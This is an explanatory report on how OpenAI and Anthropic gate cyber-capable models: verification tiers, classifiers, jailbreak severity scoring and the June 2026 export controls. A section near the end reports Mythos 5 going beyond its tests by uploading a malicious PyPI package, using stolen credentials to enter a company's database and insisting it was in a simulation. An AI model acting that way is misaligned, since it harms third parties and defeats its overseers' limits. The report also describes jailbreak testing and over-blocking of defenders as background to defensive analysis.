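| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards in most cases | Fewer refusals |
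| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | Only with separate approval |

Blue users can use the newer models, but usually with the same safeguards as the public. Only those whose organisation also has Red can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models. A likely reason for limiting Blue users is that GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users. For now, an independent researcher who passes every check gets relaxed safeguards only on less capable models.

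### The checks, step by step

Individuals must secure their accounts before verifying their identity. OpenAI requires a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security and at least one hardware security key, a small physical device needed to log in. The secret on the key cannot be copied, so a criminal who tricks someone into revealing a password still cannot log in. OpenAI announced this rule in August with a deadline of 1 September, and its help page now gives 1 October as the deadline for existing users.

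The next step is an identity check. In April, according to Willison (2026) in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, this required a photograph of a government-issued identity document, which the verification company Persona processed. OpenAI refuses anyone under 18, and Daybreak is not available in every region.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. They fill in a form, and Persona then contacts them for a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of an identity check. OpenAI separately reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability and decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned defensive work. Passing these checks fraudulently is harder than faking a single identity document, though a well-funded attacker could set up or buy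 a real company.

The applicant must also agree to use Daybreak only for lawful defensive work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI mostly relies on the applicant to keep this promise, though it can compare later requests with the stated purpose. When a hospital permits someone to test its network, for example, the agreement is between the two of them, and the published procedure does not require OpenAI to confirm each such permission with the hospital.

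Even after approval, Daybreak is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's programming app Codex, the user also has to switch it on before making a request. This keeps an engineer's ordinary work under the normal safeguards. Organisations with Red must make staff log in through the organisation's own single sign-on system. For programs that connect directly to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests, by default, only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

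OpenAI continues to monitor users after admitting them and can still block requests it considers high-risk or too ambiguous, even from Red users. But monitoring requires being able to see the requests, and OpenAI does not retain data for some business customers. In April it warned that it might limit access to permissive models for these customers and for anyone using its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user. Direct connections to GPT-6 Cyber without data retention now generally require an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

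OpenAI can also withdraw access. An individual who removes the hardware key or turns off Advanced Account Security can lose approval. They must then repeat the identity check and reapply, and may be refused. Support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant rejected by mistake may never learn why.

### Refusals, delays and mistakes

There is reasonable evidence that the safeguards hindered honest users, but much less on how often. In April, some of OpenAI's security partners said earlier models had refused dual-use questions (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). GPT-5.5-Cyber was supposed to fix this for the most trusted users, but researchers still met refusals, which fits its completion rate of 57.3%. In August, many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models (Axios,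 *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). The rise to 95% is large, but OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, so it may not match what customers experience.

From the start, OpenAI expected admission to take time. It now says that the identity check may be quick but that access also depends on a broader review. In a Hacker News thread about the April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, one user reported completing verification, but it seemed to have unlocked nothing in OpenAI's models. This is a single anecdote, but administrators now have to set so many switches that the same confusion is easy to imagine.

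OpenAI's verification process has also had at least one technical fault. OpenAI corrected it, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and told their owners to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but did not say how many people had lost access, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

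### An illustration: 100,000 applicants

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for Daybreak. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious, and the check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones.

The check admits 5 attackers and turns away 1,998 defenders, or 2% of the 99,900 honest applicants. Of the 97,907 approved users, about one in 19,600 is an attacker. Of the 2,093 people refused, more than 95% are honest. When attackers are rare, any fairly accurate check will refuse mostly honest people, because a small percentage of the many honest applicants is still more people than nearly all of the few attackers.

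A stricter check would admit fewer attackers but refuse more defenders. If it stopped 99% of attackers but refused 10% of honest applicants, it would admit 1 attacker and turn away 9,990 defenders. Keeping out four more attackers would mean refusing nearly 8,000 more defenders. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the model. One attacker with an excellent exploit-writing tool can harm thousands of organisations, while a refused defender can still use the public version or another company's product. With a less capable model, the four attackers gain little, so access for the 8,000 defenders matters more.

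Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting in, so about 40 of the 100 would succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since a verification company can recognise a face or document it has already rejected. But a criminal group with many stolen identities can make its attempts more independent than an honest person with one passport can.

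### Stolen, lent and resold accounts

The illustration assumes that the person who passes the check is the person who uses the account. Suppose that, over a year, one in every thousand honest users has an account that is used by an attacker, because someone steals it or the owner lends it out or sells access. With 97,902 honest users, that is about 98 accounts, compared with 5 from attackers who passed the check themselves. A perfect identity check would reduce the total only from 103 to 98, while halving the rate of theft, lending and resale would remove about 49.

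Many of OpenAI's rules since the spring concern the account after approval, which fits this arithmetic. Hardware keys are a strong defence against stolen passwords. They do less against malicious software on a computer where the user has already logged in, and they do not protect the API keys that programs use to connect, which are strings of text. The list of registered internet addresses helps protect API keys, since a thief who copies one cannot use it from another network.

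Lending and resale are harder to stop because the account's owner is cooperating. The owner can lend the hardware key as well, or type in someone else's requests. OpenAI forbids sharing, resale and passing on requests for outsiders, but it has to detect violations from patterns of use, such as one account investigating the systems of many unrelated companies. Consultants who test clients' networks can look much the same. Verification ties the account to a real name, which should deter its owner from breaking the rules, unless the identity was stolen. Counting the accounts that resell access understates how many people get it, since a single reseller can serve hundreds of customers.

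OpenAI permits something similar through approved partners. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and others may build the cyber models into products and services they sell, and by September they had announced more than 35 such products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the partner's customers do not get access to the model themselves. This could help a water utility with no staff able to use Daybreak directly. It also means OpenAI relies on the partner to know whose systems it is examining.

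### Wide access or a short list

OpenAI's main argument for admitting many people is that no company should decide who may defend themselves. It wants clear, objective criteria, with automated checks where possible, so that small firms can qualify on the same terms as large ones. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company also argues that time is short, because small defenders use up their head start while they wait for approval. In October, it called this head start the "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

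One argument for a short list is that an approved account at a company like Microsoft protects far more people than an individual's does, because the company reaches so many. A short list also leaves fewer accounts to steal. If 200 organisations each had 50 users, the rate in the illustration would give 10 compromised accounts a year instead of 98. Some risk would remain, and the Discord group got in despite Glasswing's short list.

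OpenAI's conduct in spring 2026 supports the argument for limiting access to a short list of users, at least for its most permissive models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos Preview to selected users, but on 30 April he announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders", as reported in *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. A week later OpenAI described the recipients as defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. From 1 June it required individual users of its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security. IT Brief New Zealand described the access rules as "tightening".

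The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. While arguing for wide access on 14 April, OpenAI had also said that models trained to be more permissive would need more restrictive deployment, and it had started GPT-5.4-Cyber with a limited group too. Verified users without access to GPT-5.5-Cyber could still get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. So they lost less than people without access to Mythos Preview. But OpenAI was still choosing who got its most permissive tool, which it had said companies should avoid.

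The criteria are also less objective than OpenAI's principle suggests. Age, a valid document and a hardware key are objective tests, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That is a judgement about importance, much like Anthropic's, and outsiders cannot check how OpenAI makes it.

The two companies' access policies have since become more alike. Anthropic introduced tiers for vetted security users in October, and OpenAI now keeps GPT-6 Cyber for a small group within Red. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts this kind of restriction as a practical way to give large vendors a head start, but points out that these vendors depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in September, when it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training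 and support over about six months. The intended recipients include open-source maintainers, water systems, local governments and small banks. The sum is ten times what Anthropic offered in model credits for Glasswing, but maintainers are still short of time.

The case for wide verified access seems strong for a model that finds ordinary flaws, because attackers could get most of the same help elsewhere. It is weaker for the models in Red. The successes OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber in August came from its own researchers and a group of trusted customers. Its researchers found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and reported them to Google, and the security firm SpecterOps said the model had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks. OpenAI could have achieved those results by giving access only to a short list of users. To show that the wider programme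 is worth its extra risk, OpenAI would need to publish what its thousands of other users have fixed.

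## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which blocks most requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer blocks, and at first only Project Glasswing's partners could use it for security work.

A model that can break into a network is also good at ordinary programming, research and office work. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had withheld these useful abilities from the public along with the dangerous ones. The split design withholds only the dangerous abilities, so it depends on software that can tell the two apart. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after a report of a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had to suspend both versions. Fable returned on 1 July.

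Anthropic has since updated the pair twice, to version 5.1 on 1 September and 5.2 on 9 November. Fable is still available to everyone, and organisations still have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For most other work, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

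### What the classifiers block

Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, but Fable also relies heavily on classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes two stages of screening. A probe, a simple detector that reads the activity inside the model, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

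Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. For example, a request to chain several exploits together is harmful, while a request to look for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it might come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to block both kinds, along with some requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls this last group the safety margin. Because classifiers make mistakes, the margin allows the model to block harmful requests even if they look somewhat safer than they are. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would annoy people with honest requests.

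In July, Anthropic published a more detailed list, which divides the ambiguous requests by risk:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
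| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Defenders also do some of the work in the prohibited category, such as checking whether an intruder could get past a company's security software. Anthropic blocks these requests because they help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work can be legitimate or criminal, depending on who does it and whether the system's owner has agreed, so Anthropic said it would block this work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

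The July rule on finding vulnerabilities looks hard to apply, because the classifier would have to predict, before the search, whether other models would find the same flaw. Fable 5.1 uses a simpler rule that Anthropic had already adopted for Claude Opus 5. Anyone may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers block searches of compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches users. A program's owner has its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version.

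This distinction doesn't help with open-source software, because attackers can read the source too. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That is probably true where somebody fixes the flaws promptly, but less likely for projects whose volunteers already have more reports than they can handle.

### The fallback and the cost of wrong blocks

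When the classifiers block a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This is much better for the user than a refusal. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model, and Fable 5.1 still used it in September.

It also limits what Fable adds for an attacker. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no additional help with cyber tasks. This conclusion is reasonable for someone who asks directly, except for the source-code searches that Fable now handles itself. But someone who gets past the classifiers would be using the stronger model.

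At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the fallback. This figure includes blocks on biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model through distillation, so cyber blocks alone were rarer. But an average over all users doesn't show how often the fallback affects defenders, who make the kinds of requests that the classifiers look for. A security engineer might trigger it every day.

The blocks also affected people outside security teams. The classifier Anthropic added in late June in response to the reported bypass flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In July Anthropic listed taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use, but according to its October help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the classifiers on its public models could still interrupt malware analysis. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*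 quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Anthropic has reduced the blocking with each update. With Fable 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The two figures measure different things, so they can't be multiplied. The fall in blocks also doesn't prove that the classifiers have become better at telling honest requests from harmful ones, because some of the September improvement presumably came from permitting source-code searches that Fable 5 would have blocked.

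Fable 5.1 also continued to block more defensive coding than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for the more capable model. The company recommended Opus 5 with verified access for security work that Fable blocked, so some defenders were better off with the weaker model.

### Thirty days of records

Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. Many business customers pay for AI services that keep none of their data, but this is no longer the default for these models. Anthropic uses the records to detect attacks that only become recognisable across many requests, which a classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss. It also uses them to find new jailbreaks and to identify requests that it should not have blocked. It has promised not to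 train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

These records are sensitive for a security team because they may describe unfixed flaws in its systems. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the research firm Forrester, raises another concern, describing "potential government visibility" and safety monitoring as "adjacent concepts". Companies outside the United States have more reason than most to worry about this.

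Anthropic's proposed solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own infrastructure, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them there. The system is not yet generally available. Until it is, customers already exempt from retention can stay exempt, and everyone else has to accept retention. Amazon's Bedrock service cannot yet support the human review of flagged conversations that Anthropic normally requires, so verified cyber access there is open only to customers with an exemption.

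### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks responses that Fable blocked only as a precaution, or sometimes a response to an ambiguous request. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker can reuse it for different purposes. Anthropic judged the bypass that preceded the June export controls to be minor.

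The safety margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks. Because the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless as well as clearly harmful ones, many successful jailbreaks produce only work that was probably harmless. If the classifiers blocked only clearly harmful requests, every successful jailbreak would produce something harmful.

Before the June launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks for rewards and found no universal one. Another outside partner asked Fable 5 for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, even when the partner added publicly known jailbreaks. However, the British AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period, so there is reason not to read too much into the other results.

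Fable 5.1 did well in similar tests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

None of these tests shows what a criminal group or an intelligence service could do with months of work. In June, some security experts doubted that the safeguards were sufficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale, rather than to resist them perfectly. This is why the 30 days of records matter so much to the company.

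### Scoring a jailbreak

The June dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

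The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A jailbreak that works for only one vulnerability scores zero.
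- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is at level 0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The severity of an old jailbreak can therefore fall as other models improve, even if the jailbroken model stays the same.

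Anthropic may raise the calculated level but never lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak had exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or could not be stopped quickly. This discretion is needed because the total score can understate the danger. A powerful, broad jailbreak scores lower if the person who found it keeps it secret, even though someone else may find it soon afterwards.

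The criteria seem to me a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first. Using them to settle an argument between a developer and a government is harder, because both sides would have to agree on what attackers can already do with other tools and on who assigns the score.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Blocking high-risk work for everyone is only tolerable if trustworthy people have another way to do it. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, with a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it replaced that level with three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

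| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
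| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can therefore use Mythos 5.2, but not to write exploits. Anthropic doesn't permit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data at any tier. OpenAI is stricter with individuals who want to use its newest models.

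Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. Defense Access requires users to give a second proof of identity at login and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team applicants must use company-controlled devices, run background checks on staff and limit where their systems can connect. Specialized Access adds a single company login and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic can enforce the rules on keys through its own software, but it asks organisations to attest that they meet several of the other requirements, such as background checks.

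Red Team applicants must also show that attacking systems is their real job. A testing firm can do this with an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a sample of recent work. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

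In October Anthropic gave five grounds on which it might refuse an organisation access. It might refuse one whose main business is not cyber defence, one whose identity it cannot verify, or one that does not meet the requirements for the tier it wants. It might also refuse an organisation that operates somewhere a government could force it to hand over access, or where others could divert the capability. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These grounds leave Anthropic a lot of discretion, particularly in judging an applicant's country. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

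Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government", though existing Glasswing members did not need new approval for current models. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier because Defense Access covers their work. But a foreign firm that tests power grids cannot get the least restricted version without a review that involves the US government.

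Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate permission for each service. It may offer a managed service, in which its staff run the model, review the results and give the client only the finished version. In October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products built on the model. It now accepts them for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, if data retention is on. Products that let customers write their own prompts remain ineligible. These limits prevent an approved firm from reselling its access.

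### Giving out findings instead of the model

The permitted services are examples of output-only access, in which defenders get the model's results but never use the model directly. Anthropic extended this approach in August by letting customers of Claude Security, its code scanner, run their scans on Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The product has since moved to Mythos 5.2. A customer on an Enterprise plan selects a body of code, and the scanner returns a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit, and any further work on the patch uses whichever models the customer already has.

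Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos into their products. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and others were already building an earlier model, Opus 4.7, into theirs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. This could reach far more defenders than the verification programme. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to apply for Red Team Access and would have little use for it, but it may well already pay for a product that could run Mythos in the background. This kind of access is also easier to scale because automation removes much of the labour.

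The risk is lower because an attacker can't steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns. Someone with stolen code might still get it scanned, but would need another tool to write exploits. For open-source code, the scanner adds little risk because the public version of Fable can now search source code too.

Output-only access suits repetitive jobs with a clear product, such as scanning and patching. It is much less useful for penetration testing or investigating a live intrusion, where the defender has to ask new questions as the work goes on. It also does not add people to review patches. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security alongside the August changes and directed part of it at patching, but the fund consists of credits for using Claude.

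### The model's own conduct

All these rules concern what users may do with the model. They rely on the model staying within the task an honest user gives it, and Claude models have sometimes gone beyond it.

On 9 September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The tests had fictional targets, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning in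 the incidents, but no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what they did.

No outsider had misused the models, and vetting the testers more carefully would not have prevented any of this. The open connection was not the only problem either. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the AI Security Institute, in which it had internet access by design.

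The models in all these tests ran without cyber safeguards, as is normal in tests of what a model can do. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. So the classifiers offer some protection against misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse by its users, and vetted customers lose part of that protection when they get fewer blocks. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but Red Team customers do give it such instructions.

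In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has added monitors that can stop a model while it is working, and these reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. The verification programme also requires Red Team and Specialized customers to limit where their systems can connect. If the customer sets these limits correctly, they restrain a reckless model as well as a dishonest employee.

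## The June 2026 US export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the licence requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were legal.

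### From launch to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials on an unrelated subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy did so the same day, but also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

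On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. The models were still running at 5:21 p.m., when a formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

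Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a licence for sending either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access to it, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain the danger in the letter. In export law a "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as a bank in London.

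Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and a billing address does not show citizenship. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off all customers to be sure of complying. OpenAI checks identity documents for its verified security users, but Anthropic would have had to run similar checks on the hundreds of millions of people to whom it said it had deployed Fable.

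Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks soon stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained under the controls until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew them for both models. Anthropic reopened Fable the next day. Although it no longer needed a licence, the company was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for the rest of Project Glasswing's partners, American and foreign.

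### Three explanations for the order

Amazon's report is the best-documented cause. Its researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to what they had found.

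Anthropic then repeated the work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the one exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said that Amazon's findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the AI testing centre in Lutnick's department, tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, even before the changes that followed the report.

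The comparison is a good answer to the claim that Amazon had uncovered a dangerous capability, but a weaker one to the fear of future jailbreaks. Fable is the same model as Mythos 5 with more blocks, so a better bypass could release abilities that Haiku does not have. At least one official seems to have reasoned this way, telling Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Fixing Amazon's jailbreak could not resolve this concern, because Anthropic had conceded at launch that any model's safeguards can probably be bypassed somehow. The same objection would apply to every public release of a model this capable.

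Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a different explanation at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI and did not give the results.

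This is hard to reconcile with Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), in which an official said on the day of the order that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Lutnick's letter also came only a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for a new evaluation. An older one may have existed, since the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. In that case, Kessler's account of the risk assessment could be true, and Amazon's report could explain the timing of the order.

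The official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is the head-start argument applied to the government's own networks. But when Lutnick eased the controls, the reasons given in the letters were Anthropic's safeguards and commitments. The reported passages of the letters don't mention repairs to government systems.

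The third explanation concerns who already had Mythos. The administration had approved access for 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* (Asia Business Daily) reports that all three main South Korean operators denied involvement. SK Telecom, the one known to have joined Glasswing that month, said there was no basis for linking it to China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that suspicions about a China-linked group with access to Mythos contributed to the order.

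A source close to Anthropic said the company had already cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. Even if the suspicions of Chinese access were right, they had nothing to do with Fable, and removing one customer would have dealt with them. They may help explain why officials no longer trusted Anthropic's assurances when Amazon's report arrived.

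Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. There isn't enough public evidence to settle the question, but the government made its decision by private letter and stated no evidence for it, which does little to rule out a political motive.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

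Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the classifier blocks routine defensive work that many other models will do. The security benefit was therefore probably small.

The government gained more from Anthropic's promises. Anthropic will give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its technical staff will help the agencies test them. It will quickly tell the agencies about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government testing and research. It also promised to work with other companies and the government on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

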